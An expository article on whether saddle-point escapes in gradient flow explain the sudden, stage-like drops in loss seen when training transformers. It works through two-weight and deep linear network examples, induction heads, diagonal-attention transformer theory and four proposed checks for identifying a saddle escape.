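# Do saddle escapes explain why transformers learn in sudden stages?

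## What a saddle escape is and how to tell one

A transformer is the type of neural network behind most current language models. It takes in a sequence of tokens (words, pieces of words or other symbols) and predicts what comes next. Its behaviour depends on many numbers, called weights, which start out random. Training changes the weights bit by bit to improve the predictions. The loss measures how bad the predictions are on average. In many experiments, the loss barely changes for a long stretch, called a plateau, and then drops quickly. After the drop, the network can often do something it could not do before.

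Gopalani and Hu (2025), in *What Happens During the Loss Plateau?*, give a clear small example. They trained a one-layer transformer on sequences of 16 numbers. The network had to output the first number and then the sum of each neighbouring pair, modulo 17. Early on it learned to copy the first number, which takes no addition, but got most of the rest wrong. At one point about four in five of its output tokens matched the next token. The loss hardly moved between roughly step 50 and step 150, then fell abruptly as accuracy became nearly perfect. During the plateau, attention, the part of a transformer that moves information between positions, was already shifting towards the numbers that each sum needed.

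*In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (Olsson, Elhage and colleagues, 2022) reports a related event in language models. It occurred early in training at every model size examined, provided the model had more than one layer. Within a narrow window, a circuit called an induction head forms, the model becomes much better at using earlier text to predict later text, and the loss curve shows a small bump. The paper also notes that this matters for safety, because dangerous abilities could appear just as abruptly.

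Saddle escape is one proposed explanation. On this account, training has brought the weights close to a point where the loss is almost flat in every direction, though at least one direction leads downhill. The plateau lasts until the weights have moved far enough in that direction for the slope to become noticeable.

### Fixed points and saddles

The gradient of the loss is the list of its slopes, one for each weight. Gradient descent moves every weight a small step against its slope, then recomputes the gradient and repeats. If the steps become infinitely small, the weights follow a differential equation, dθ/dt = −∇L(θ), where θ stands for all the weights and L for the loss. Most of the proofs are about this idealised version, called gradient flow. Real training takes finite steps, estimates the gradient from random batches of data and usually uses an optimiser such as Adam, which rescales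 the step for each weight separately. A theorem about gradient flow therefore may not hold for a real training run.

A fixed point (or stationary point) is a setting of the weights at which the gradient is zero. Gradient flow that starts exactly there never leaves. Minima and saddles are both fixed points, but at a saddle the loss falls in at least one direction. Close to a saddle all the slopes are tiny, so the weights move slowly even when they are far from a minimum.

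The simplest example has two weights. Saxe, McClelland and Ganguli (2013), in *Exact solutions to the nonlinear dynamics of learning*, arrived at it by breaking a larger linear network into independent parts. Suppose a network multiplies its input first by u and then by v, and the correct answer is s times the input. For inputs of unit size the loss is

L = ½(s − uv)²

and gradient flow gives

du/dt = v(s − uv), dv/dt = u(s − uv).

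At u = v = 0 both right-hand sides are zero, so the origin is a fixed point. It is a saddle because the loss falls in one direction and rises in another. When s = 1, the loss at the origin is ½. For small nonzero x, it falls to ½(1 − x²)² along the line u = v = x and rises to ½(1 + x²)² along u = −v = x.

The equations also explain the delay. u changes at a rate proportional to v, and v at a rate proportional to u, so both change slowly when both are small. If u and v start at 0.01, the loss starts at 0.50 and is still 0.46 after 3 units of time. It then falls to 0.05 after 5 units and 0.002 after 6. The weights grow exponentially from the start, but the loss depends on their product, which is too small to lower the loss much during the first 3 units. If u and v start at 0.5, there is no plateau, and the loss falls from 0.28 to 0.04 in one unit of time.

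Those two runs differ in their initialisation scale ε, which is the typical size of the random weights at the start of training. Many theoretical results hold only in the limit where ε goes to zero. At larger scales, the same architecture can learn smoothly, without stages.

Some saddles are harder to leave than others because of the curvature of the loss, which is described by the Hessian, the matrix of all second derivatives. A saddle is strict if its Hessian has a negative eigenvalue, meaning that the loss has negative curvature in some direction. At the origin of the two-weight loss, the eigenvalues are s and −s, and for positive s the negative one belongs to the direction u = v. With a third weight w, the loss becomes ½(s − uvw)², and every second derivative at the origin is zero, so the saddle is non-strict, or degenerate. The loss still decreases along u = v = w = x, where it is about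 ½s² − sx³ for small positive x, but this decrease appears only in the third derivative.

Each additional layer makes the loss flatter around the origin, where all the weights are zero. Innocenti, Singh and colleagues (2024) state in *Only Strict Saddles in the Energy Landscape of Predictive Coding Networks?* that in a linear network with H hidden layers, the first downhill direction at the origin appears in the derivative of order H + 1. Negative curvature appears in the second derivative, so a search for it alone can miss the downhill direction when there is more than one hidden layer. Rawal and DeWeese (2026), in *A Theory of Saddle Escape in Deep Nonlinear Networks*, describe the same problem in deep nonlinear networks that start from small weights.

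In *The loss landscape of deep linear neural networks*, Achour, Malgouyres and Gerchinovitz (2021) trained five-layer linear networks with Adam, starting each run near either a strict or a non-strict saddle, at a distance of about 10% of the saddle's norm. Adam left the strict saddles quickly, but near the non-strict ones it often spent many passes over the data on a plateau that could be mistaken for the end of training from the loss alone. Randomness in the gradient helps training escape strict saddles, though according to *Large Language Models as Nonlinear Dynamical Systems* (2026), the time spent near a saddle can still dominate training.

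### Attention heads and induction heads

Inside a transformer, each position in the sequence has a vector that the layers read from and add to. Attention layers consist of heads that work in parallel. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, write a head in terms of its query, key, value and output matrices. If xᵢ is the vector at position i, the head does the following.

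- It computes a query W_Q xᵢ for position i, and a key W_K xⱼ and a value W_V xⱼ for each position j up to and including i.
- It takes the dot product of the query with each key, which gives a score for each position.
- It applies the softmax, which exponentiates the scores and divides by their sum. The results are positive attention weights that add up to one.
- It averages the values using those attention weights, multiplies the average by the output matrix W_O and adds the result to xᵢ.

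In an attention head, the query and key matrices determine where information comes from, and the value and output matrices determine what the head copies. Much of the theory is about linear attention, a simplified version without the softmax.

An induction head needs two such heads in different layers. In the sequence A B C A B, the sensible guess for the next token is C, because C followed B last time. In the earlier layer, a previous-token head copies into each position a record of the token just before it, so the vector at C now records that B came before it. In the later layer, the induction head at the final B has a query that matches keys carrying a record of B. It therefore attends to C and raises the probability that C comes next. The rule works for any tokens, including random sequences new to the model.

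People connect this circuit with saddles because each part is of little value until the other exists, as with u and v. Only the later head uses the previous-token head's record, and it has nothing to match without that record. The same is true inside a single head, where the query matrix matters only through its product with the key matrix, and the output matrix only through its product with the value matrix. If all four matrices are zero, the gradient for each is zero too. A transformer's loss therefore has many fixed points that could be saddles, though this doesn't show that training goes near any of them.

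### Three claims under one name

In saddle-to-saddle dynamics, training passes close to a sequence of saddles, and the loss plateaus near each one and drops between them. Researchers use the term for claims of quite different strength.

The geometric claim about a given plateau, in one kind of training run, is that the weights stay near a saddle and the loss drops once they have moved away along a downhill direction. Researchers often suggest this without testing it. In *What needs to go right for an induction head?*, Singh, Moskovitz and colleagues (2024) trained a small two-layer transformer whose accuracy stayed at about 50% before jumping to nearly 100%. They wrote that the plateau "may be indicative of a saddle point", but their experiments addressed other questions.

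The initialisation claim adds that training visits saddles because it starts from small weights. *Alternating Gradient Flows* (Kunin, Marchetti and colleagues, 2025) calls this a conjecture for networks in general. Proofs exist for linear networks and for some two-layer nonlinear networks on particular data, but *Learning Neural Networks by Neuron Pursuit* (2025) lists the full course of training, especially in deeper networks, as an open problem. Networks can also reach saddles without starting from small weights. In *Saddle-to-Saddle Dynamics Explains A Simplicity Bias Across Neural Network Architectures*, Zhang, Saxe and Latham (2025) started linear networks from large weights with a special low-rank structure, well away from any saddle. The loss fell quickly at first but still went through plateaus afterwards. So the geometric claim can hold for a network even when the initialisation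 claim does not.

The evidence is weakest for the claim that the same mechanism produces sudden gains in language models. In *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of research on the internal workings of neural networks, Barez, Wu and colleagues describe the link between specialised attention heads and saddle-to-saddle dynamics as "not yet fully established in realistic transformers". A sudden gain on a test may not even correspond to a plateau in the loss, since a score that counts only exact answers can jump while the probability of the right answer rises smoothly.

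### Four checks

A flat loss curve is weak evidence for a saddle, because other things can also flatten the curve. The softmax can make gradients vanish when it puts almost all its weight on one position. Some skills may also appear less often in the data than others, so the network learns them late. Four checks distinguish a saddle escape from these alternatives.

1. On the plateau the gradient nearly vanishes, and the network computes the function of an identified fixed point.
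2. The unstable direction at that fixed point predicts what the network learns next.
3. The length of the plateau varies with the initialisation scale as the theory predicts.
4. An intervention that removes or strengthens the escape direction changes the plateau as predicted.

The two-weight network passes all of them, which makes it a useful model of what a pass looks like.

The first check is whether the plateau lies near a fixed point. At u = v = 0.01 the gradient has length 0.014 and the network's output is close to zero, its value at the origin. The check requires both a small gradient and a matching output, because any gently sloping region could have a small gradient, and weights that are still moving fast could produce an output like the one at a fixed point. In larger networks, the natural candidates for fixed points are solutions that a smaller network could also express. Zhang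 and colleagues show how such solutions become fixed points of the larger network, but whether they have found all the fixed points is an open question. Some plateaus meet the check only approximately because they lie at near-stationary points, where the gradient is very small but vanishes only in some limit, such as an infinitely long context. *Incremental Learning of Sparse Attention Patterns in Transformers* (2026) cites work that describes the stages of learning short-range token statistics in this way.

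The second check requires a prediction that could be made before the drop. If s is positive, the unstable direction is u = v, so the product uv will become positive. If s is negative, the direction is u = −v and the product will become negative. Kunin and colleagues make much more ambitious predictions for two-layer networks. Near a saddle, they divide the neurons into active ones and dormant ones, whose weights are close to zero. How fast a dormant neuron grows depends on how well its output correlates with the error left by the active neurons. From this they calculate which neuron becomes active next, when, and how far the loss then falls. A match on those quantities is much stronger evidence than observing that networks learn simple things before complicated ones, which several rival theories also predict.

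The third check is to divide the starting weights by ten and measure how much longer the plateau lasts. In the two-weight network with s = 1, it lasts about 2.3 units of time longer (the natural logarithm of ten) for any small starting point. The delay can depend far more strongly on the initial scale in deeper networks, and Rawal and DeWeese prove that it grows as a power of 1/ε once three or more layers start small. The increase should match the predicted form, because changing the initial weights alters many things about training and could lengthen the plateau for another reason.

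Interventions test for a saddle escape most directly. If training holds v at 1 in the two-weight network, the loss becomes ½(s − u)², and u converges to s without a plateau. If s is positive and the weights start with u = −v, gradient flow takes them to the origin and they stay there, because the starting point has no component along the escape direction.

Gopalani and Hu ran the corresponding experiment on their transformer. Multiplying attention to the correct positions by ten from the start of training made the network converge sooner, and multiplying it by 0.2 or 0.5 prolonged the plateau. When they installed the final attention weights and embeddings (the vectors that represent the tokens) at the start and retrained the rest, the plateau largely disappeared. Installing the final weights of the feed-forward layers, the other main component of a transformer, did not have this effect. Their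 model used linear attention, so vanishing softmax gradients could not have caused its plateau. These results place the bottleneck in attention, but showing that a saddle slowed attention would also require evidence of a fixed point and an escape direction.

The choice of intervention matters too. In grokking, a network's accuracy on unseen examples jumps long after it has fitted its training examples. *Feature Lottery?* (2026) interprets the delay as time spent near a saddle, with the exit time set by noise and by weight decay, which steadily shrinks the weights during training. When weight decay was switched off, accuracy on unseen examples stayed at about 1% in all three runs, which fits the saddle account. But weight decay acts on every weight, not just on the escape direction, and Barez and colleagues describe a rival explanation in which a circuit that memorises competes with a more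 efficient one that generalises, and weight decay favours the efficient one. Both explanations give weight decay a central role, so switching it off does little to decide between them.

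## Linear networks, where the stages can be calculated

A linear network multiplies its input by several weight matrices in turn, with no nonlinear step between them. A product of matrices is another matrix, so the extra layers don't let the network compute anything new, but they do change how it learns. The output depends on products of weights, as in the two-weight network, and training can go through plateaus and sudden drops in the loss. With two weight matrices and suitable data, a short formula gives the timing of every drop.

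### One S-curve for each mode

Suppose the inputs are whitened, meaning that each has variance one and no two are correlated. The data then affect training only through the matrix of correlations between the inputs and the correct outputs. A singular value decomposition splits this matrix into modes. Each mode pairs a pattern across the inputs with a pattern across the outputs, and its singular value s measures how strongly the two are correlated.

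Saxe and colleagues rewrote gradient flow in terms of these modes and found that the two layers strengthen each other within a mode, while different modes compete, which pushes them onto separate directions among the hidden units. If the modes start on perpendicular directions, they never compete, so these starting points form an invariant manifold, a set of weight settings that gradient flow never leaves. On this manifold, each mode behaves like its own two-weight network, with a weight u into the hidden layer, a weight v out of it, and a target s.

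As before, du/dt = v(s − uv) and dv/dt = u(s − uv), so u² and v² change at the same rate. Their difference u² − v² therefore stays constant, and weights that start equal remain equal. Let a = uv be the strength of the mode. By the product rule,

da/dt = (u² + v²)(s − a) = 2a(s − a).

This is the logistic equation, and its solution is an S-curve:

a(t) = s / (1 + ((s − a₀)/a₀) e^(−2st)).

If both weights start at ε, then a₀ = ε². The mode reaches half its final strength when the second term in the denominator equals one, which happens at

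t = (1/2s) ln((s − a₀)/a₀).

For small ε this is roughly ln(1/ε)/s, so stronger modes come first, and every mode comes later as ε shrinks. Going from 10% to 90% of the final strength takes ln(81)/(2s) however small the starting weights were, so the drops stay just as steep.

The delay comes from multiplying two layers together. Nam, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, compare the two-layer case with a model that has a single weight θ for each input. There dθ/dt = s − θ, so θ moves fastest at the very start and there is no plateau. They also point out that the delay requires the two layers to be of similar size. If one is much larger, it hardly moves, and the smaller one learns almost as if it were alone. For example, if s = 1 and the layers start at u = v = 0.001, the mode is half learned after 6.9 units of time. If they start at u = 1 and v = 0.000001, which gives the same product,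 this takes only about 0.6 units. A network can therefore start with almost zero output and still have no plateau.

### Two modes, with and without a plateau

A network with two modes, s = 2 and s = 1, has the loss ½(2 − a₁)² + ½(1 − a₂)². The loss is 2.5 when the network has learned neither mode and 0.5 when it has learned only the stronger one. If all the weights start at ε = 0.001, the formula gives half-way times of about 3.6 and 6.9.

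| Time | Strength of the s = 2 mode | Strength of the s = 1 mode | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 2.50 |
| 2 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 2.49 |
| 3 | 0.15 | 0.00 | 2.21 |
| 4 | 1.63 | 0.00 | 0.56 |
| 5 | 1.99 | 0.02 | 0.48 |
| 6 | 2.00 | 0.14 | 0.37 |
| 7 | 2.00 | 0.55 | 0.10 |
| 8 | 2.00 | 0.90 | 0.01 |

The loss falls from 2.5 to about 0.5, pauses, then falls to zero. When the stronger mode is half learned, the weaker one has reached only 0.14% of its final strength.

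At ε = 0.3, the half-way times are about 0.8 and 1.2. The weaker mode is 31% learned when the stronger one is half learned, and the plateau between the drops disappears. The loss falls from 2.24 to 0.32 after one unit of time and 0.01 after two. Both runs use the same architecture, data and learning rule.

Even with small weights, separate stages appear only when the modes have sufficiently different time scales, as Nam and colleagues note. If the singular values were 2 and 1.9, the half-way times at ε = 0.001 would be less than 0.2 apart. The stronger mode takes 1.1 units of time to rise from 10% to 90%, so the two rises would overlap and the loss curve would show one drop.

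The pauses in the table are at saddles. Every choice of which modes to learn gives a fixed point, so with two modes there are four kinds: neither learned (loss 2.5), only the stronger (0.5), only the weaker (2.0), and both (0). All but the last are saddles. *Gradient Flow Equations for Deep Linear Neural Networks* (Wendin and Altafini, 2025) surveys the general result. With squared loss, enough data, and hidden layers at least as wide as the output, every fixed point of a linear network is either a global minimum or a saddle, so there are no other minima where training could get stuck.

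Doubling the weights in one layer and halving them in the next leaves the output unchanged, so each kind of fixed point forms an unbounded family of weight settings, none of them isolated. The function a network computes is therefore a better guide to which saddle it is near than its individual weights are.

### From special starting points to random ones

The formula assumes that the modes start along perpendicular directions and that u and v start equal. Random weights satisfy neither condition, but the second matters little near the origin. Because s − uv is almost s there, u + v grows like e^(st) while u − v shrinks like e^(−st), so u and v become nearly equal while both are still tiny.

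Saxe and colleagues tested the formula on a network trained from small random weights to map 32 input patterns to 1,000 features each. The features were generated from a branching tree, so some patterns resembled each other more than others. The predicted S-curves reasonably approximated the measured ones. They also roughly matched the curves of a network with a nonlinear activation function (tanh) on the same task, although Saxe and colleagues warned that this agreement probably depends on the problem.

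Jacot, Ged and colleagues (2021) turned the idea into a general conjecture in *Saddle-to-Saddle Dynamics in Deep Linear Networks*. They conjectured that when a linear network of any depth starts from random Gaussian weights, in the limit where the size of those initial weights goes to zero, training passes from the origin to a saddle of rank one, where the network has learned a single mode, then to a saddle of rank two, and so on until it reaches a minimum. The effective width, which is the smallest number of hidden units that could compute the same function, increases by one at each new saddle. In one of their experiments, a network with four weight matrices was trained to fill in the missing entries of a 10 × 10 matrix of rank three. Its loss had three plateaus, one for each saddle on the way to the minimum.

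They proved only the first transition, from the origin to the rank-one saddle. The result holds with probability one for two or three weight matrices. For more than three, they guarantee a probability of at least one half, because they could not rule out that training gets stuck at the origin or at saddles connected to it. Two obstacles kept them from proving the later transitions. The random starting weights ensure that training leaves the origin in a typical direction, but it might reach the next saddle along an exceptional direction that has no component in the escape direction. In deeper networks, the rank-one saddle also has a different shape from the origin, with positive curvature in some directions, so the same argument doesn't directly apply.

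Jacot and colleagues also showed that how small the starting weights must be depends on the width of the network. Suppose each hidden layer has w units and the starting weights have variance w^(−γ). As w grows, the network starts close to a saddle and far from any global minimum if γ is above 1, and close to a global minimum and far from every saddle if γ is below 1. In their experiments with γ below 1, the plateaus disappeared as the networks got wider.

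*Silent Alignment in Two-Layer Linear Networks* (Martin, Bach and Biroli, October 2026) calculates the whole sequence exactly for one kind of random start. The inputs are whitened, the output matrix starts at zero, and the input matrix starts with random perpendicular columns of equal length, scaled by ε. In the limit of small ε, the network has learned every mode with s above roughly ln(1/ε)/t by time t, and none below it, as long as it has enough hidden units. Between these learning times it sits at strict saddles, where it computes the best approximation of the corresponding rank. At ε = 0.001 and t = 5, the threshold is 1.4. This agrees with the table, where the network has learned the s = 2 mode by then but not the s = 1 mode. Earlier papers had described this sequence for two-layer networks. The newer results concern what happens during the first plateau and in very large networks.

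During the first plateau, the directions of the network's modes line up with those of the data while their strengths and the loss stay near their initial values. Martin and colleagues call this silent alignment. It happens because a mode's strength grows like e^(2st) near the origin, which makes stronger modes outgrow weaker ones long before any of them is large enough to affect the loss. In the worked example, the s = 2 mode is about 55 times stronger than the s = 1 mode at t = 2, yet the loss has only fallen from 2.50 to 2.49. The time alignment takes doesn't depend on ε, whereas the first drop in the loss comes later as ε shrinks.

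A sequence of escapes can also leave no visible steps in the loss. Martin and colleagues let the numbers of inputs, hidden units and outputs grow together, so that the singular values fill a continuous range. The network still learns strong modes before weak ones, but neighbouring modes rise almost together, so after the first plateau the loss declines smoothly, without further pauses. A large model with many skills of nearly equal strength could have a smooth loss curve for the same reason, even if each skill had grown from almost nothing along its own unstable direction.

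### Depth and the length of the plateau

With more weight matrices, the wait at the origin changes from a logarithm of 1/ε to a power of it. Suppose a mode passes through L layers and has the same weight w in each. Its strength is w^L, and gradient flow gives

dw/dt = w^(L−1) (s − w^L).

While w is small, the last factor is close to s. For L = 2 the equation is then dw/dt = sw, so w grows exponentially and the time it takes to reach a fixed size depends on ln(1/ε). For L = 3 it is dw/dt = sw². The relative growth rate is then sw, which is smaller when w is smaller, and the time is about 1/(sε). In general, for L above 2, the time is about 1/((L − 2)sε^(L−2)). If s = 1 and every weight starts at 0.01, w reaches 0.5 after about 4 units of time with two layers, 98 with three and 5,000 with four. Jacot and colleagues derived the same dependence on ε for the first escape from random weights.

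Depth causes extreme delays when each extra layer multiplies the signal by another small number. If the weights each start at 0.01, for example, the product of four is 10⁻⁸. Saxe and colleagues instead started the product at 0.001 at every depth, which for four weights means each starts at about 0.18. They found that even a very deep linear network need be only a finite amount slower than a shallow one. When they trained networks with up to 100 layers on images of handwritten digits, learning times levelled off with depth.

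Rawal and DeWeese turned this observation into a theorem about nonlinear networks. It covers fully connected networks with a single output, squared loss and a smooth activation function that passes through zero with a positive slope, such as tanh. The first r layers start at scale ε and the rest at ordinary size. The time to the first escape then depends on r as it does on L in a linear network.

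| Layers that start small | Escape time grows as | Effect of dividing ε by ten |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | a constant | almost none |
| 2 | ln(1/ε) | adds a fixed amount |
| 3 | 1/ε | about 10 times longer |
| 4 | 1/ε² | about 100 times longer |

The total number of layers affects only the constant factor. The proof works because a smooth activation function is almost a straight line near zero. While the signals inside the network are small, the network behaves almost like a linear one, and the sizes of its small layers stay approximately balanced, as u and v do. The hard part was showing that the errors in this approximation stay small until the escape.

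The escape time is also inversely proportional to Γ, the length of the vector of correlations between the target and each input. To test this, Rawal and DeWeese gave a network two equally strong target features and rotated them so that their contributions to Γ increasingly cancelled. The escape slowed by the predicted factor, although neither feature had become weaker. They also computed Γ for two image datasets, MNIST and CIFAR-10. After setting the constant with a single run on MNIST, they closely predicted the escape times for other starting scales and for CIFAR-10. The agreement still held when they switched from gradient flow to ordinary gradient descent with random batches.

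The theorem requires Γ to be greater than zero. If the target is the product of two independent inputs that are symmetric around zero, it is uncorrelated with either input, so Γ is zero and the theorem gives no escape time. Any escape would have to come from the curved part of the activation function, and its timing would be different. Many tasks used to train small transformers depend on combinations of tokens rather than single tokens, so the formula doesn't automatically apply to them.

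### Several features in one escape

A network with small starting weights does not have to learn in a series of stages. Rawal and DeWeese proved that their networks leave the first saddle once, and that all the target features they learn during this escape grow together, in proportions set by the data. This happens because their networks have a single output, so the correlations between inputs and outputs form a vector, which has only one direction and so only one growth rate. In a network with several outputs, these correlations form a matrix, which can have several singular values and so several growth rates.

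The linear case shows how much this matters. Take two whitened inputs and a starting scale of 0.001.

- A network with two outputs has to produce 2x₁ on one and x₂ on the other. The correlation matrix has singular values 2 and 1. The loss starts at 2.5 and drops twice, at 3.6 and 6.9.
- A network with one output has to produce the sum, 2x₁ + x₂. The correlation vector is (2, 1), and its only singular value is √5, or about 2.24. The loss again starts at 2.5, but it drops once, at about 3.3, and the network learns both terms at the same time.

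The number of stages depends on how the weights are connected as well as on the number of outputs. In a diagonal linear network, which Nam and colleagues use as their main example, each input has its own pair of weights and shares no hidden units with the others. With one output, this network still learns 2x₁ + x₂ in two stages, at 3.6 and 6.9, because the weights for x₁ and x₂ can only grow separately. For the same function, data and starting scale, the loss can therefore drop once or twice, depending on which weights the inputs share.

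Rawal and DeWeese checked the joint escape in a nonlinear network with three target features. They measured how the network's overlap with the first feature grew and used it to predict the overlaps with the other two. The predictions matched the measured overlaps without any fitting. Their result covers only the time up to the first escape, and only the part of each feature that a linear function could capture. The network may well learn the remaining, nonlinear part of the target in further stages, but they leave that question open.

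This is a reason to read loss curves cautiously. One plateau and one drop may be a complete escape, with no earlier or later stages of the same kind. Two abilities that appear at the same drop may share an escape direction without either depending on the other. Anyone who claims that a drop is one stage in a sequence has to identify the next saddle and show that training stops there.

### The four checks on a network with two modes

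In the two-mode network with ε = 0.001, all four checks can be done by calculation.

The gradient norm is 0.003 at the start, rises to about 1.5 during the first drop, and falls to 0.16 on the second plateau. There, the network computes almost exactly the same function as at the saddle where it has learned only the s = 2 mode. The gradient isn't very small on this plateau because the weaker mode has been growing all along, so training passes farther from the second saddle than from the first. Starting from ε = 10⁻⁶ reduces the minimum gradient norm on this plateau to 0.01. In a real network with moderately small weights, later saddles may be hard to recognise from the gradient alone.

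The unstable directions at both saddles correctly predict which mode the network learns next and how much the loss falls. At the origin, the weights grow along two unstable directions, at rates 2 and 1. The faster direction belongs to the s = 2 mode, so the network should learn that mode first, lowering the loss by 2. At the next saddle, only the direction of the s = 1 mode is still unstable, and following it should lower the loss by the remaining 0.5.

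**The effect of the starting scale.** Dividing ε by ten should delay the first drop by ln(10)/2, or 1.15, and the second by ln(10), or 2.30. At ε = 0.0001 the half-way times are 4.8 and 9.2, as predicted. These delays distinguish saddle escapes from an explanation in which some parts of the data are merely slower to learn. A one-layer model whose inputs have unequal variances also learns some inputs before others, but dividing its small starting weights by ten barely changes when it learns them.

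**Interventions on the escape direction.** If the weights of the s = 2 mode start at exactly zero, the network never learns that mode, and the loss settles at 2.0. If they start at 10⁻⁸ while the others start at 0.001, the order of learning reverses. The weaker mode reaches its halfway point at time 6.9 and the stronger one at 9.4. The loss goes from 2.5 to 2.0 to 0, passing a saddle that the original run never visited. Both runs use the same data, so a theory that ranks features only by strength or simplicity would predict the wrong order for the second run.

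## Transformers with diagonal attention weights

An attention head contains two products of weight matrices, query with key and value with output, but the softmax and the surrounding layers rule out the exact solutions that exist for linear networks. In *Transformers learn through gradual rank increase* (2023), Boix-Adserà, Littwin and colleagues gave the first proof that a form of transformer learns by passing from saddle to saddle. They kept the softmax and allowed any number of layers. To make the problem tractable, they used diagonal query, key, value and output matrices and trained only those, keeping the feedforward layers fixed.

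### Why only products matter

A diagonal matrix multiplies each coordinate of a vector by its own number and never mixes coordinates. If the query and key matrices have q₁, q₂, … and k₁, k₂, … on their diagonals, the score between two positions with vectors x and y is

q₁k₁x₁y₁ + q₂k₂x₂y₂ + …

Each query weight therefore affects the output only through its product with the key weight for the same coordinate. The value and output weights pair up in the same way. Let u be the list of all key and value weights, and v the list of all query and output weights. The network's output has the form h(x; u ⊙ v), where x is now the whole input and ⊙ multiplies two lists entry by entry. The function h contains everything else, including the softmax and the feedforward layers. If the vectors have d coordinates, each head has 2d pairs of weights.

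This is a drastic simplification. A diagonal head can't copy information from one coordinate to another, so it would struggle to keep a record of the previous token separate from the current token, as an induction circuit requires. In exchange, gradient flow becomes simple:

duᵢ/dt = vᵢgᵢ, dvᵢ/dt = uᵢgᵢ.

Here gᵢ is the rate at which the loss falls as the product uᵢvᵢ increases. In the two-weight network it was s − uv. In a transformer it depends on all the attention weights, so learning one coordinate can speed up or slow down learning another.

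As in the two-weight network, uᵢ² − vᵢ² stays constant, which leaves only one number to follow for each pair. A convenient choice is the sum wᵢ = uᵢ + vᵢ, which obeys dwᵢ/dt = gᵢwᵢ. Because uᵢ² − vᵢ² is only about ε², the two weights are almost equal in size by the time they are large.

### A long wait and a short drop

Near a fixed point, gᵢ barely changes. If gᵢ is positive, wᵢ grows like ε e^(gᵢt) and reaches ordinary size at about t = ln(1/ε)/gᵢ. If gᵢ is negative, the sum shrinks and the difference uᵢ − vᵢ grows instead, so the two weights end up with opposite signs. In both cases the loss stays flat until some pair becomes large.

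The loss then drops as the new pair and the pairs already active move to another fixed point. How long this takes doesn't depend on ε. Smaller starting weights therefore lengthen the plateaus but not the drops, as with the S-curve for one mode of a linear network. If we measure time in units of ln(1/ε), the loss curve approaches a staircase as ε goes to zero.

The inactive pairs are zero at each of these fixed points. For each inactive pair, the Hessian has eigenvalues gᵢ and −gᵢ, just as it had s and −s at the origin of the two-weight loss. Any inactive pair with a nonzero gᵢ therefore makes the fixed point a strict saddle.

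### A race between coordinates

Boix-Adserà and colleagues turn this picture into an algorithm that gives the order and timing of all the drops. It writes the size of wᵢ as ε^(bᵢ) and measures time in units of ln(1/ε). All the weights start at about size ε, so every bᵢ starts at 1. (The summary box in the paper sets them to 0, but the proof uses 1.) During a plateau, bᵢ falls at the rate gᵢ. A pair becomes active with a positive product when bᵢ reaches 0, and with a negative product when bᵢ rises to 2. The algorithm repeats three steps:

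1. Calculate gᵢ for every inactive pair at the current fixed point. The time left for that pair is bᵢ/gᵢ if gᵢ is positive, (2 − bᵢ)/|gᵢ| if it is negative, and infinite if it is zero.
2. Activate the pair with the shortest time left, and update the other bᵢ to reflect their growth during the wait.
3. Train the active pairs until they settle at a new fixed point, which is where the next plateau occurs.

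Suppose there are two pairs, with initial gradients g₁ = 2 and g₂ = 1. The first pair becomes active at time 0.5. By then b₂ has fallen from 1 to 0.5, so the second pair is halfway to becoming active on the logarithmic scale. If its gradient is still 1, it becomes active 0.5 units later, at time 1.0. If learning the first pair has cut the second pair's gradient to 0.25, the second pair becomes active 2 units later, at time 2.5.

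A diagonal linear network with two correlated inputs behaves exactly this way. Suppose both inputs have variance one, and their correlations with the target give initial gradients of 2 and 1. Once the network has learned to use the first input, it has accounted for part of what the second could predict.

| Correlation between inputs | g₂ after the first drop | Second pair becomes active at |
|---|---|---|
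| 0 | 1 | 1.0 |
| 0.375 | 0.25 | 2.5 |
| 0.5 | 0 | never |
| 0.625 | −0.25 | 6.5 |

In the last case, the correct weight on the second input is negative, although that input correlates positively with the target. The second pair takes so long because it grows towards a positive product during the first plateau and then has to reverse.

The pair with the largest gradient isn't always the next to become active. A pair with gᵢ = 3 and bᵢ = 1 takes 0.33 units of time to become active, while one with gᵢ = 1 and bᵢ = 0.2 takes only 0.2. Predicting the next drop therefore requires knowing the sizes of the inactive weights as well as the curvature at the saddle.

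While a head's value-output products are all zero, its output is zero regardless of where it attends, so gᵢ is exactly zero for its query-key pairs. The query and key weights can therefore start to grow only after the head has learned to copy something.

By the theorem, the weights at any rescaled time between two drops converge, as ε goes to zero, to the fixed point that the algorithm gives. Each drop adds at most one active pair. The rank of a diagonal matrix is its number of nonzero entries, so each drop can raise the rank of either the query-key product or the value-output product by one, in one head of one layer.

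### What the assumptions exclude

The theorem covers every stage, whereas Jacot and colleagues' proof for deep linear networks covers only the first escape. But the theorem requires assumptions about the training path to hold at each stage.

One assumption of the theorem is that only one pair becomes active at each stage. A layer with several heads violates this at the first stage. When all the attention weights are zero, the heads are interchangeable, so matching pairs in different heads have the same gradient and become active at the same rescaled time. Boix-Adserà and colleagues apply their theorem to layers with any number of heads, but they test its assumptions in an experiment with only one head.

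Each fixed point must also be a strict minimum with respect to the active weights, meaning that any small change to their sizes raises the loss. This excludes networks in which changes to two active pairs can cancel out and leave the output the same. It can also exclude losses with an exponential tail, such as the cross-entropy loss that language models use. If a network classifies its training data perfectly, this loss keeps falling as the weights grow, so it has no finite minimum. Boix-Adserà and colleagues suggest that regularisation, which penalises large weights, might solve this problem.

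A third assumption is that small disturbances at the start of a drop don't change where it ends. The function h must also be smooth. This excludes ReLU, a common activation function with a sharp corner, but allows GeLU, a smoothed version of ReLU used in many transformers. The proof is for gradient flow and doesn't cover Adam.

To test the theory, Boix-Adserà and colleagues trained a single diagonal head to imitate another diagonal head with random weights. The inputs were 1,000 random sequences of ten tokens, with each token a 50-dimensional vector. They varied ε from 0.1 to 10⁻³². Plotted against t/ln(1/ε), the loss curves converged to a staircase as ε shrank, and some steps were already visible at ε = 0.01.

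At five random times in the run with the smallest ε, they then added noise with a standard deviation of 0.05 to every weight that was no longer negligible. The weights soon returned to their earlier values, as they should near a strict minimum. Smaller disturbances at the start of a drop didn't change its outcome either.

### Rising rank in vision and language models

Boix-Adserà and colleagues also trained ordinary transformers, with full matrices, trainable feedforward layers and the usual starting weights. They trained vision transformers on the image datasets CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and ImageNet, and the language model GPT-2 on Wikitext-103, a collection of Wikipedia articles. The main runs used the Adam optimizer.

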